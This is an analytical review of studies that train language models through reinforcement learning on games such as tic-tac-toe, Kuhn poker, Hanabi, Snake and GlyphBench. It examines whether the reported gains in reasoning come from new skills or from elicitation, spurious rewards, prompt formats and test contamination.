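Training against the random program failed completely. In an article about the project, Liu and colleagues explain that the model could earn a reward only if every move it made in a game was legal. If 80% of its moves were legal, it would get through five moves about a third of the time and ten moves about a tenth of the time. Self-play probably avoids this problem because when one side makes an illegal move, the other side wins, so even a poor player has some wins to learn from.

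The model did learn to play by training against the two language-model opponents, Gemini and Mistral. Its win rate against Gemini rose from zero at step 16 of training to 62.5% at step 384. But its average score on the eight reasoning tests fell from 34.0 before training to 33.4 after training against Gemini and 29.6 after training against Mistral. With self-play on the same game, the average reached 43.4.

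Liu and colleagues' explanation is that self-play creates an adaptive curriculum. A fixed opponent has fixed weaknesses, so the model can learn to exploit them and then stop improving. A copy of the model improves at the same rate, so old strategies stop working and the difficulty stays about right. Their evidence is that the self-play model kept winning 51% to 52% of its games against a version of itself from 16 steps earlier. This is weak support, since near copies are evenly matched whether or not they're learning anything useful. The win rate against Gemini also rose by 25 points between steps 128 and 384, which suggests the model was still learning.

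Still, the comparison counts against one simple explanation of SPIRAL's results, that any reinforcement learning on any game will raise a base model's scores. But the 10-point gap between self-play and the Gemini opponent may overstate the benefit of self-play, because training against fixed opponents lowered some scores. On AMC-23, a set of competition problems, the model fell from 42.4 to about 30 after training against either fixed opponent.

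A second research group, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025, *MARSHAL*), found a similar problem with fixed opponents. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B, a post-trained model, on Kuhn poker against a program that plays the game's optimal strategy. This copy played Kuhn poker almost as well as a copy trained by self-play. But on the five other games they tried, it scored zero, on a scale from the worst result observed to the best possible, while the self-play copy did reasonably well on most of them.

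Training against an optimal opponent may be particularly ineffective for this purpose. Many different ways of playing earn the same average result against it, so the reward can't distinguish between them. But a copy that trained on tic-tac-toe against a search program showed a milder version of the same pattern. It scored higher than its self-play counterpart at tic-tac-toe (88.0 versus 75.3 when moving first) but lower at Connect Four (20.4 versus 30.7).

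### Games the model had not played

Liu and colleagues also tested SPIRAL on three games that weren't part of its training. In Snake, players steer snakes around a grid to collect apples. In Pig Dice, a player can keep rolling for points but loses the turn's points by rolling a one. In Truth and Deception, one player knows which of several statements is true and tries to mislead the other. The table gives win rates against Gemini 2.0 Flash. The instruct model is a post-trained model without the game training.

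| Game | Base model | Instruct model | After self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe (trained) | 17.5% | 52.7% | 54.3% |
| Kuhn poker (trained) | 21.5% | 48.5% | 53.9% |
| Simple Negotiation (trained) | 15.6% | 46.2% | 33.2% |
| Snake | 7.8% | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| Pig Dice | 0.2% | 97.6% | 99.8% |
| Truth and Deception | 49.6% | 75.5% | 84.0% |
| Average | 18.7% | 57.6% | 59.5% |

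SPIRAL training raised the base model's average win rate on the three new games from 19% to 72%. But the instruct model averaged 66% on them without any game training, so only about 6 points of the 53-point gain go beyond what ordinary post-training can provide. On the three games used in SPIRAL training, the instruct model did slightly better on average than the SPIRAL-trained model.

The base model probably played badly largely because it struggled to make legal moves. It did worse than random play at both tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker. At the start of training, self-play games lasted an average of 1.7 moves. A win at tic-tac-toe takes at least five, so many games must have ended with a move the engine couldn't accept. By step 128, the average had risen to 7.6 moves.

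Pig Dice is the clearest case. The base model won 0.2% of its games and the instruct model won 97.6%, a difference far too large to come from better judgement about when to stop rolling. The high scores are also suspicious because luck plays a large part in the game, so nobody should win 99.8% of the time against a competent opponent. Gemini was probably playing very badly or breaking the rules.

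Liu and colleagues also present Pig Dice as evidence that particular skills carry over. In matches between models that were each trained on a single game, the poker specialist won 91.7% of its Pig Dice games, the tic-tac-toe specialist 56.7% and the negotiation specialist 1.1%. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that poker teaches reasoning about probability. But the negotiation specialist won 98.6% of its Pig Dice games against Gemini, so it can presumably play the game competently. Its 1.1% looks more like a fault in how it responded in the matches against the other specialists than a weakness in probability.

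The other two new games fit the claim better. The tic-tac-toe specialist did best at Snake, with 56.0%, and the negotiation specialist did best at Truth and Deception, with 55.8%. The same two specialists also came first against Gemini, but all three specialists were within 3 points of one another on each game, so any match between skills and games is slight.

Tests on harder versions of the training games, with a five-by-five tic-tac-toe board, a five-card poker deck and negotiation over eight resources, give stronger evidence of near transfer. They compare the self-play model with one trained to imitate expert games, which had also learned to make legal moves. On the original games, the self-play model won 47.1% and the imitation model 39.1%. On the harder versions, the self-play model still won 36.1%, while the imitation model dropped to 18.4%. In poker, the self-play model fell only from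 53.9% to 50.1%. Self-play seems to have taught the model something about these games that copying a stronger player did not, although the tests had no instruct model for comparison.

### Adding cooperation and multi-agent systems

Unlike SPIRAL, MARSHAL starts from a post-trained model and includes a cooperative game. Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and Mini Hanabi. In Hanabi, players see each other's cards but not their own, and must use limited hints to play the cards in the right order. Both players earn a point for each card they play successfully, so the game isn't zero-sum.

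Points that arrive during the game allow a more precise way of assigning credit. SPIRAL gives every response in a game the same advantage. In MARSHAL, the credit for a turn is the sum of the rewards from that turn to the end, minus the average for that player's role:

$$A_k = \sum_{j \ge k} r_j - \text{mean}(R^{p})$$

If four turns earn rewards of 1, 0, 1 and 0, the sums from each turn onward are 2, 1, 1 and 0, so the last move gets no credit for earlier points. Yuan and colleagues also ran SPIRAL's method on their three games, and it scored 24.9 on Mini Hanabi, compared with 54.3 for their own method. Both methods use a separate average for each role, but Yuan and colleagues found that this made little difference in Hanabi, where both players earn similar rewards.

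Yuan and colleagues tested the trained models on a larger game similar to each training game: Connect Four, Leduc Hold'em (a poker game) and Simple Hanabi. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by as much as 28.7% at Leduc Hold'em. An 8-billion-parameter model improved more, from 7.3 to 53.9 at Leduc Hold'em and from 4.6 to 37.3 at Simple Hanabi, but it had started well below the smaller model at both games. It may have been losing games by writing too much, since the researchers recorded losses from overlong responses in some of their other tests, and it's unlikely to have been so much worse at strategy.

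Yuan and colleagues give two explanations of their Mini Hanabi results that can't both be right. A model trained only on tic-tac-toe scored 50.5, which they offer as a sign that skill at competitive games can carry over to cooperative ones. A model trained only on Kuhn poker scored 45.0. But a model trained on both scored 24.5, which they describe as the natural result of leaving cooperative games out of training. The simplest alternative is that results vary a lot between training runs.

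MARSHAL is most distinctive for testing models in systems where several copies of a model work together. In MAD, two copies argue for different answers before a judge, while in AutoGen the copies cooperate on a solution. The table shows averages over seven tests of mathematics and general knowledge.

| Setting | Qwen3-4B | SPIRAL | MARSHAL, all three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model alone | 60.74 | 63.75 | 62.79 |
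| MAD (debate) | 72.45 | 73.41 | 75.96 |
| AutoGen (cooperation) | 79.14 | 80.05 | 82.15 |

MARSHAL's gains were 3.5 points in debate and 3.0 in cooperation, and the 8-billion-parameter model's were 2.6 and 3.9. The largest single improvement, 10 points on AIME in AutoGen, amounts to three questions out of 30, but the averages all improved. In failed debates over GPQA questions, the trained model was also less likely to ignore what the other side had said or stray from the task.

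Yuan and colleagues argue that competitive games prepare a model for debate and cooperative games for teamwork. In debate, the specialists in tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker beat the Hanabi specialist, but in AutoGen the Kuhn poker specialist tied with it at 81.54. The benefit also doesn't seem to track skill at the games very closely. When Yuan and colleagues used SPIRAL's method on their games, the model scored only 5.5 at Simple Hanabi, compared with 36.8 for MARSHAL, yet its AutoGen average was just 1.8 points lower.

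### Repeat tests by other groups

MARSHAL's single-model results also provide an outside check on SPIRAL, which raised a post-trained model's score by 3.0 points. Almost all of that gain came from two of the seven tests. On AMC-23, the model answered four more of the 40 questions correctly. On AQUA, a multiple-choice algebra test, its score rose from 39.8 to 51.2. Without any game training, the same model scored 80.7 on AQUA when it was part of a debate, so it could already solve most of the problems.

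Li and colleagues found smaller effects in GameSmith. They used SPIRAL's three games and its separate baselines, but started with models that had already been trained to imitate a stronger player. Self-play then raised four models' scores by 0.2 to 1.9 points. This fits the pattern of small gains for models that have had other training, but it doesn't test the large gains SPIRAL reported for base models.

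Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Stratagem*, came closer to doing that because they ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base as a comparison for their own method. The results were mixed. On Minerva Math, their SPIRAL model scored 42.3, almost exactly the published figure, while the untrained model scored about 24. On AMC-23, it scored 45 to the untrained model's 50, a difference of only two questions. On MATH500, it scored about 71, compared with 78.2 in the SPIRAL paper.

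Some of the shortfall may be due to a smaller training budget. Feng and colleagues report using about 30 GPU-hours for their own training and say they ran SPIRAL under the same configuration, whereas the original SPIRAL runs took about 200 GPU-hours on faster processors. Their results therefore don't fully replicate the original ones, but they shouldn't be counted as a failed replication either.

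Groups also report different scores for the same model before game training, which affects the size of the gains they measure. *Self-Play Search Distillation for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Base on game moves ranked by a search procedure. The model's average over six mathematics tests rose 12.5 points, from 24.1 to 36.6. Liu and colleagues' scores for the same model before game training average 32.4 on what appear to be the same six tests.

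The untrained model's reported score on MATH500 rose from 65.8 in the project article to 73.4 in the current paper. The current tests include worked examples in the base model's prompt, which probably help it answer in the expected form. The 7.6-point increase on this test is larger than the 4.8-point gain that the current paper reports from self-play.

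## Single-player games as training for visual, mathematical and general reasoning

Liu and colleagues credit much of SPIRAL's success to an opponent that improves along with the model. Sudoku, mazes and many arcade games have no opponent, so a model that trains on them has to learn from a score or a solved puzzle. A common method is to let the model try a game several times and compare the attempts with one another. Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026), in *GlyphBench*, a large collection of text games, give the advantage of attempt $i$ in a group of $G$ attempts as

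$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for solving a puzzle and 0 for failing. If the model succeeds in 8 of 32 attempts, each success has an advantage of 0.75 and each failure has an advantage of −0.25. If it succeeds in all 32 attempts or in none, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them.

The model therefore needs puzzles that it sometimes solves, and without an opponent, the designer has to set the right difficulty. *LogicPuzzleRL* (Wong, Deng and colleagues, 2025) trained a model on logic puzzles and moved it up a level once its accuracy on both the intermediate steps and the final answers passed set thresholds. *Play to Generalize* (Xie, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on the arcade game Snake, using only positions in which the snake was one to five squares long. With longer snakes allowed, the model averaged 60.6 on the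 paper's main tests instead of 62.3.

### Snake and rotated objects

Xie and colleagues' method, ViGaL (Visual Game Learning), trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a post-trained model that accepts images and text, on two tasks. In the Snake task, the model sees an image of a ten-by-ten board with two snakes and some apples, along with a list of coordinates. It has to name the best next move and every move that would kill its snake. The best move is one that brings the snake closer to the nearest apple without killing the snake. The reward depends on whether the model's answers are right.

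During this training, the model answers questions about single positions from games played by a small separate program. In the rotation task, which is even less like a game, the model sees pictures of an object before and after it is rotated and has to decide whether it made a quarter turn or a half turn.

After training on both tasks, the model's score on MathVista, a set of mathematics problems with pictures, rose from 68.0 to 71.9, and its average over three visual mathematics tests rose from 47.7 to 50.6. On MMMU, which has college-level questions in many subjects, it improved from 54.3 to 58.0, but on the harder MMMU-Pro it improved only from 37.0 to 37.4. Its average on a broad set of vision tests, such as reading documents and recognizing objects, barely changed, from 72.4 to 72.2. Four models that other groups trained from the same Qwen model on mathematics or similar reasoning data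 averaged between 67.4 and 71.8 on these vision tests, so game training seems to have damaged general vision less than those methods did.

The largest gain was on counting and arithmetic questions about pictures of coloured blocks, where the score rose from 54.9 to 81.7. But six models that other groups had trained from the same starting model scored between 65.1 and 83.4, and two beat the game-trained model. Some of the six had practised on similar questions. Even so, the starting model's score was evidently easy to raise, so most of the 27-point gain probably isn't specific to games.

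As a control, Xie and colleagues also trained the model on the same Snake positions but rewarded it for matching random moves. This model averaged 49.4 across visual mathematics, geometry and the block questions, compared with 49.1 for the starting model and 62.3 for the model trained with correct answers. Seeing Snake boards and practising the answer format is therefore not enough to produce the improvement. However, the control doesn't show that the answers have to come from a game, since any task with reliable answers might have worked as well.

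### Mathematics in the game prompts

Xie and colleagues' model practised some coordinate geometry along with the games, because its training prompts included advice written by GPT-4o. The advice for Snake was to find the nearest apple by calculating Manhattan distances (the number of horizontal steps plus the number of vertical steps). Each rotation prompt included one of five suggested methods, such as comparing polar angles or checking a rotation matrix against the coordinates of a point, with a short worked example. These prompts are hard to reconcile with the abstract's claim that the model improved "without seeing any worked solutions, equations, or diagrams".

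Xie and colleagues measured the effect by training versions without the advice:

| Training | Visual mathematics | Geometry | Block questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 44.8 | 54.9 |
| Snake, no advice | 48.0 | 50.1 | 80.4 |
| Snake, with advice | 49.4 | 55.0 | 82.6 |
| Rotation, no advice | 48.9 | 54.8 | 80.4 |
| Rotation, with advice | 49.3 | 57.9 | 80.7 |

Training on Snake raised the visual mathematics score by 1.7 points with the advice and 0.3 points without it. The advice also accounts for nearly half of Snake's gain in geometry. Averaged over the three columns, it accounts for only 2.8 of the 13.2 points gained from Snake, but the block questions dominate that average. Rotation depended on the advice much less than Snake did, and kept 1.2 of its 1.6 points in visual mathematics without it.

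Differences of a point or so between single training runs could be due to chance, so these shares are rough. Still, the evidence that Snake on its own improves mathematics is weak. Xie and colleagues also found that Snake helped most with questions about coordinates and algebraic expressions, while the rotation game helped most with angles and lengths. They attribute this to the different skills the two games require. But the advice in the prompts follows the same division, so it could have produced the pattern.

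Most of the benefit didn't depend on the images. A model trained on Snake using only text descriptions of the board averaged 59.6, compared with 62.3 for the version trained with pictures. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) points out that a higher score on a visual reasoning test doesn't show whether a model has become better at seeing or at reasoning. For Snake, the text-only result suggests that better vision explains little of the gain.

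### Game data compared with mathematics data

Xie and colleagues report that their model outperforms models trained specifically on mathematics. The closest comparison is MM-Eureka-Qwen-7B, which another group trained from the same starting model on visual mathematics problems. The game-trained model averaged 50.6 on the three visual mathematics tests and MM-Eureka averaged 50.1, although MM-Eureka did better on MathVista.

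The reported 28.7-point lead in geometry comes from one test, on which MM-Eureka scored 3.8 and the starting model scored 45.6. Training on mathematics is very unlikely to have destroyed the model's knowledge of geometry, so a problem with the format of its answers is a better explanation. On the other geometry test, MM-Eureka was ahead by 53.1 to 51.0. Overall, the two models look about equally good at mathematics, which is still interesting because one of them was trained on Snake and rotated objects.

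When Xie and colleagues trained their game model further on MM-Eureka's mathematics data, its average visual mathematics score rose to 51.8. Game training may therefore add to the gains from mathematics practice, as it seemed to in SPIRAL, but neither study had a control with the same amount of extra training.

Tong, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Code2Logic*, used the same training method for every dataset they compared, which isolates the effect of the data better than comparisons with other groups' models do. They had language models write the code for games such as Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, and used that code to generate questions about pictures of the game. A typical question is where the player will be after moving left, up, down and down. Running the game code gives the answer, so the supply of questions is practically unlimited.

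Tong, Tang and colleagues trained models on questions from 20 games and kept ten other games for testing. The table shows how many points Qwen2.5-VL-7B improved on each test, as reported in the 2026 conference version of their paper, *Game-RL*. Three of the seven vision tests are in mathematics.

| Training questions | Ten unseen games | Seven vision tests |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 on geometry and functions (MAVIS) | +0.5 | +1.6 |
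| 8,000 mostly on geometry (Multimodal-Open-R1) | +1.2 | +1.9 |
| 8,000 on varied mathematics (MultiMath) | +1.3 | +2.9 |
| 5,000 on games | +2.8 | +2.4 |
| 5,000 on games and 8,000 from MultiMath | +3.8 | +3.3 |

The 2025 version included only the first two mathematics datasets, and Tong and colleagues concluded that game data generalized better. In the later version, they added MultiMath, which did better than games on the vision tests, and claimed only that the benefits were comparable. Whether games appear to beat mathematics can therefore depend on which mathematics problems they are compared with. Games did well considering that they supplied fewer questions and that the tests favoured mathematics. The mixture did best, but it also had the most questions.

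Training on a wider variety of games may also help. A smaller model trained on about 5,000 questions improved more when the questions came from 20 games than when they came from four, although even with 20 games it gained only 1.2 points on the vision tests. The larger improvement with more games fits the results from CoinRun, where more levels made memorising less useful.

Tong and colleagues also read 140 of one model's answers to the vision tests from before and after training. Its reading of the image had improved in 19 cases and worsened in 8, while its written reasoning had improved in 12 and worsened in 9. They present this as evidence that both improved. The counts support that for vision, but 12 against 9 is too close to be much evidence about reasoning.

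### Logic puzzles and small tests

Wong and colleagues trained a text model on seven kinds of puzzle, including Sudoku, nonograms (grids that the solver fills in using number clues) and puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model's average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 44.5 to 48.2.

The gain came almost entirely from three small tests. The model correctly answered two more of the 30 questions on AIME 2024 and three more of the 40 on AMC23. Its biggest improvement was on Gaokao 2024, based on the Chinese university entrance exam, where its score rose from 33.0% to 47.3%. These percentages are consistent with 13 more correct answers on a test of 91 questions. On the four larger tests, its score fell by an average of 0.7 points, with a rise of 0.9 on MATH and losses on the other three. There was no comparison with a model trained on anything other than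 puzzles, and two of the puzzles, magic squares and sums with letters in place of digits, are themselves arithmetic exercises.

The gains were largest on problems of medium difficulty, while scores on the easiest and hardest problems stayed flat or fell slightly. Wong and colleagues argue that medium problems need the kind of step-by-step elimination that the puzzles teach. A simpler explanation is that the model already solves most easy problems and has little chance with the hardest ones, so anything that made it more consistent would mainly help in the middle.

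### A hundred games against a hundred problems

GlyphBench makes the most direct comparison so far between training on games, on mathematics and on programming. Its games show the world as a grid of characters, with a legend explaining what each symbol represents, such as water, a tree or the player. The model chooses an action such as moving right, receives a new grid and continues for up to 512 moves. Unlike in ViGaL's training, the model's earlier moves affect the positions it faces later.

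Creus Castanyer and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on 100 of these games, which included puzzles, dungeon exploration, survival and short arcade games. Training took 100 updates, each based on 1,024 attempts. On new levels of the same games, its average score rose from 0.012 to 0.319 on a scale from −1 to 1. They used the same settings to train one copy of the starting model on 100 difficult mathematics problems and another on 100 programming problems.

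The transfer test was Reasoning Gym, a collection of program-generated problems in areas such as algebra, geometry, graphs and games. Each model attempted each of 3,100 problems three times. The game-trained model got 63.48% right, compared with 62.29% for the mathematics-trained model, 58.98% for the programming-trained model and 56.04% for the starting model. Training on games therefore raised the score by 7.4 percentage points, 1.2 more than training on mathematics did.

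Creus Castanyer and colleagues see this as evidence that games can produce stronger transfer than mathematics or programming. But the comparison may have favoured games, because each game could generate new levels while the mathematics run reused the same 100 problems. If that run also had 100 updates, the model attempted every problem about a thousand times. Its training score rose quickly and then levelled off, which suggests that it had little left to learn from them. A few thousand different problems would have been a fairer control. The settings may also have favoured games, because similar ones had worked well on Snake, and the researchers report no separate tuning for mathematics or programming.

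The margin over mathematics is also small, at 1.2 points. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.38 to 2.02 points, but this covers only the uncertainty from testing, not the variation between training runs, and each subject had only one run. If repeated runs varied with a standard deviation of just 1 point, games would lead by 1.2 points or more about one time in five even if the two kinds of training were equally good. On pass@3, the mathematics-trained model was slightly ahead, with 74.74% against 74.19% for the games-trained model.

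### Longer limits and unfinished answers

The result also depends on how much the models may write. Creus Castanyer and colleagues repeated the test with several limits on the length of an answer, including the reasoning:

| Limit in tokens | Starting model | After game training | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 21.2% | 23.4% | 2.2 |
| 8,000 | 44.1% | 53.3% | 9.2 |
| 16,000 | 54.2% | 62.6% | 8.4 |
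| 32,000 | 56.0% | 63.5% | 7.4 |

The mathematics-trained model did best at the two shortest token limits and roughly tied with the game-trained model at 16,000 tokens. The game-trained model did better only at the longest limit.

With a limit of 32,000 tokens, the starting model still ran out of space on 22.6% of its answers. After game training this fell to 6.5%, and the average answer shrank from about 12,100 tokens to 7,700. The trained model therefore finished another 16% of its answers, and if slightly under half of those were correct, they would account for the whole 7.4-point gain. Among finished answers, at most 72% were correct before training and at most 68% after it, so there's no sign of better accuracy. However, the newly finished answers may have been to harder problems, which would hide a real improvement.

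This training could plausibly shorten the model's answers, because it allowed at most 4,096 tokens per move. But shorter answers can't fully explain the higher score. Doubling the limit from 16,000 to 32,000 tokens raised the starting model's score by only 1.8 points, and the game-trained model did better with 16,000 tokens than the starting model did with 32,000. Perhaps some of the starting model's longest answers were repeating themselves and would never have finished, or perhaps the game-trained model reasoned better. A control trained only to reach an answer within the limit could help distinguish these possibilities.

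Mathematics and programming training also reduced the number of unfinished answers, so, as Creus Castanyer and colleagues point out, shorter answers can't on their own explain the differences between the three subjects. Shorter answers could still explain much of the improvement that all three made over the starting model.

### Gains on closer and more distant tests

Outside Reasoning Gym, the benefits largely disappeared. MathArena, which draws on recent mathematics competitions, and SWE-bench, which asks a model to fix problems in real software, gave these results:

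| Test | Starting model | After game training | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| MathArena | 78.55% | 78.42% | −2.46 to +2.19 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 9.60% | 7.20% | −4.80 to 0.00 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 7.99% | 8.85% | −1.56 to +3.30 |

The MathArena interval is consistent with a small gain, but not with one close to the 7 points on Reasoning Gym. The fall on SWE-bench Verified is 12 tasks out of 500 and the rise on Pro is 5 out of 576, and either could easily be chance. Creus Castanyer and colleagues didn't report these tests for the mathematics-trained and programming-trained models, so it's unknown whether those kinds of training would have done better.

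The results within Reasoning Gym don't fit well with the idea that transfer simply fades with distance from the games. With 8,000 tokens, the game-trained model improved by 16.1 points on graph problems, 12.3 on algebra and 3.0 on geometry, compared with 8.2 on the category made up of games. Tong and colleagues' three models similarly gained between 1.2 and 3.8 points on unseen games and between 1.9 and 2.7 on the general vision tests. If the models had mainly learned how to play games, they should have improved much more on other games than on charts and science questions.

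The form of a problem may matter more than its subject. Like the training games, Reasoning Gym's problems come from programs with exact rules, and each question contains most of what a solver needs. Competition mathematics depends more on knowing useful theorems and tricks, which games don't supply. The limit on answer length could also matter. MathArena allowed about 65,000 tokens per answer, so a model that had learned to finish sooner would have had less of an advantage there.

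SWE-bench resembles a game in that the model has up to 50 turns to act, see what happens and decide what to do next, whereas Reasoning Gym requires a single answer. If training on games had given the model a general skill at acting over many turns, it should have helped most on SWE-bench. Across both versions of the test, the model solved 94 of 1,076 tasks before game training and 87 after. But a model this small may lack the programming knowledge to solve most of the tasks however well it plans, so the same experiment with a stronger model would be a better test.

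## Whether games teach new ability or draw out ability the model already had

Much of the GlyphBench model's gain on program-generated problems could have come simply from finishing more answers. That would be elicitation, in which the model more reliably uses an ability it already had, rather than learning a new one. The difference affects how far game training could go. Elicitation stops helping once it has brought out what earlier training put into the model, but if games teach new skills, harder games and stronger opponents could keep teaching them.

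The boundary between teaching an ability and drawing one out isn't sharp. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) describes a scale with four steps. At the first, training makes behaviour that the model already produces often more consistent. At the second, it makes rare behaviour more common. At the third, it leads to behaviour that the model would practically never have produced, usually with the help of search or interaction with an environment. At the fourth, reward alone achieves nothing, and the model needs new information or tools.

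### What each explanation predicts

| Measurement | Prediction if games elicit | Prediction if games teach |
|---|---|---|
| Pass@k with many attempts | Little or no gain | A gain, including on problems the model never solved before |
| Post-trained models | Small gains, because earlier training drew out most of the ability | Gains closer to those of base models |
| Other model families | Large differences, depending on pretraining | Similar gains in any model that can learn the games |
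| Training without games | About the same gain | A smaller gain |

None of these tests is decisive. SPIRAL's gains were 1 to 2 points on post-trained models and 8 or more on base models, which could mean that the games elicit existing ability or that post-trained models had already learned what the games teach. In the last row, a control without games that does equally well would show that the games weren't necessary, but both models could still have learned the same new skill, one from games and the other from mathematics problems.

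### Gains from random rewards

Rewarding a model at random can raise its mathematics score, even though random rewards can't teach it mathematics. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model with extra mathematics in its pretraining, on mathematics problems. Rewarding correct answers raised its MATH500 score by 29.1 points, from 49.4. Rewarding answers at random raised it by 21.4 points, rewarding only answers that matched a chosen wrong answer raised it by 24.1, and rewarding any answer in the requested box, right or wrong, raised it by 13.8.

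Random rewards can change a model in a consistent direction because of how the training algorithm, GRPO, limits its updates. GRPO compares several attempts at the same problem, so random rewards push each word's probability up about as often as down. But GRPO also limits how far a round of updates can move that probability, typically to 20% either way. Past a limit, only pushes back toward the starting value take effect.

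*Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the effect. A word with a probability of 0.85 has limits of 0.68 and 1.02. Its probability can fall below the lower limit, where only updates that raise it count, but it can't exceed the upper limit because no probability is above 1. Random rewards therefore tend to make the word even more likely. They have no such tendency for a word with a probability of 0.5, because its limits are 0.4 and 0.6 and its probability can cross either one.

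Training with random rewards strengthens the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, for example, often writes Python code in its solutions, although it can't run the code. Before training, it did this in 65% of its MATH500 answers, and 61% of those were correct, compared with 28% of the others. After training, about 95% of its answers included code. Shao and colleagues got much of the benefit without any training by making the model start each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy by 15 points.

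Researchers still disagree about the cause. When Shao and colleagues removed GRPO's limit, the consistent improvement disappeared, which supports their account. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, calls the question open. It also describes a study that concludes that the limit's effect is too small to matter and that models outside the Qwen family can benefit too.

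The results of the original experiments clearly depended on model family, since OLMo2-7B improved only when the rewards were correct. But family may matter less than stage of training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes giving sequences of random tokens to a version of OLMo 2, with an instruction to solve the mathematics problem, and then rewarding it by coin toss. Its accuracy on held-out problems rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. The outcome was very different without the instruction. The model had no problem to solve and the rewards carried no information, so it must already have been able to do much of the mathematics in the held-out problems.

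This result makes large gains after training on poker seem less surprising. But not every update produces large gains. SPIRAL's model got worse on average when it trained against Gemini or Mistral, and Xie and colleagues' Snake model barely improved when it was rewarded for matching random moves.

A closer test would be to repeat SPIRAL's self-play but pick the winner of each game at random. SPIRAL's run against a random opponent can't replace this test, because the model hardly ever earned a reward in that run. The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends baselines of this kind for all research on reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

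### The form of the answer

Much of the gain from random rewards may be recovery from a bad prompt. Chat models are trained to use a template, a set of markers that show who is speaking, but base models aren't. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 50.6 on MATH500 with the template and 72.2 without it. The model that Shao and colleagues trained with random rewards scored 70.8, no better than the untrained model without the template. Training with correct rewards reached 78.5, so about 6 of the original 29 points of improvement went beyond what a better prompt could provide.

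The same model also scored 19.4 points higher with one prompt unrelated to the task than with the default prompt, according to the project's website, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*.

Wu and colleagues also tested Qwen3-4B-Base, the main model in SPIRAL and GameSmith. On MATH500 it scored 68.0 without the template and 37.6 with it. SPIRAL and GameSmith report starting scores between 63 and 73, so this particular problem can't explain most of their gains. But other tests may have similar problems. On Minerva Math, a set of university-level science and mathematics questions, the untrained model scored 10.3 in Wu and colleagues' audit and about 24 in the game studies. Since the same model's score can vary this much without training, training could also raise it substantially without improving the model's mathematics.

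### Test problems in the pretraining data

A model may also have memorized the answers to test problems. To test this, Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked them to continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and Llama-3.1-8B in 3.8%. Qwen also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated problems. On LiveMathBench, a set of problems published after Qwen was released, it completed none of the problems word for word.

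Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with fractions, squares and cubes. On these, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily only with correct rewards. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance. They conclude that random rewards had mainly helped the model recall memorised answers. But the arithmetic experiment also used a different kind of reward, with partial credit for close answers, and long calculations may leave less room for helpful habits such as writing code. The experiment is therefore good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that memory explains the whole effect on MATH500.

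The audit gives these figures for Qwen3-4B-Base:

| Test | Problems completed word for word from the first 60% |
|---|---|
| AMC | 33.7% |
| MATH500 | 21.8% |
| AIME 2024 | 16.7% |
| Minerva Math | 0.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% |

If game training mainly helped the model recall answers, the gains should be largest on the tests at the top of this table. Feng and colleagues reran SPIRAL and found the opposite, with a large gain on Minerva Math and a slight fall on AMC-23. Recall therefore can't be the main explanation of that result, but the form of the answers could be, given how unstable Minerva scores are. Memorised answers also can't explain SPIRAL's success at unfamiliar games.

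Contamination still makes the size of the gains on MATH500 and AMC hard to interpret. Recent problems would be a safer test, and the GlyphBench model, which was trained on different games, did not improve on them.

### Whether the base model could already find the solutions

Pass@k is a more direct way to look for new abilities. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva Math, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did.

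Training can raise pass@1 while lowering pass@256. Suppose a model solves problem A on 20% of attempts and problem B on 2%. Its average pass@1 is 11%, and with 256 attempts at each problem it will almost certainly solve both. Training then raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero, because the model has stopped using the unusual approach that B requires. Pass@1 rises to 45%, while pass@256 falls from nearly 100% to 50%.

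In a single training run, Yue and colleagues saw pass@1 on the training problems rise from 26.1 to 42.5 while pass@256 declined. They also found that the base model assigned high probability to the trained model's solutions, so it could plausibly have written them. They conclude that current reinforcement learning makes models better at finding solutions they could already produce, without enabling them to produce new ones.

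One objection is that a model given many attempts can reach a right answer by bad reasoning. Yue and colleagues checked solutions by hand and found at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 hardest school-level problems the base model had solved. But guessing is easier on AIME, where every answer is a whole number below 1,000, and their check covered only a few AIME problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proposes a stricter measure that requires both the answer and the reasoning to be correct. By this measure, a 32-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning stayed ahead of its base model up to 1,024 attempts.

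Another objection is that the training may have been too short or too narrow. In *ProRL* (2025), Nvidia researchers trained a small model for much longer on a wider range of tasks and reported that it could solve some kinds of problems that the starting model never solved.

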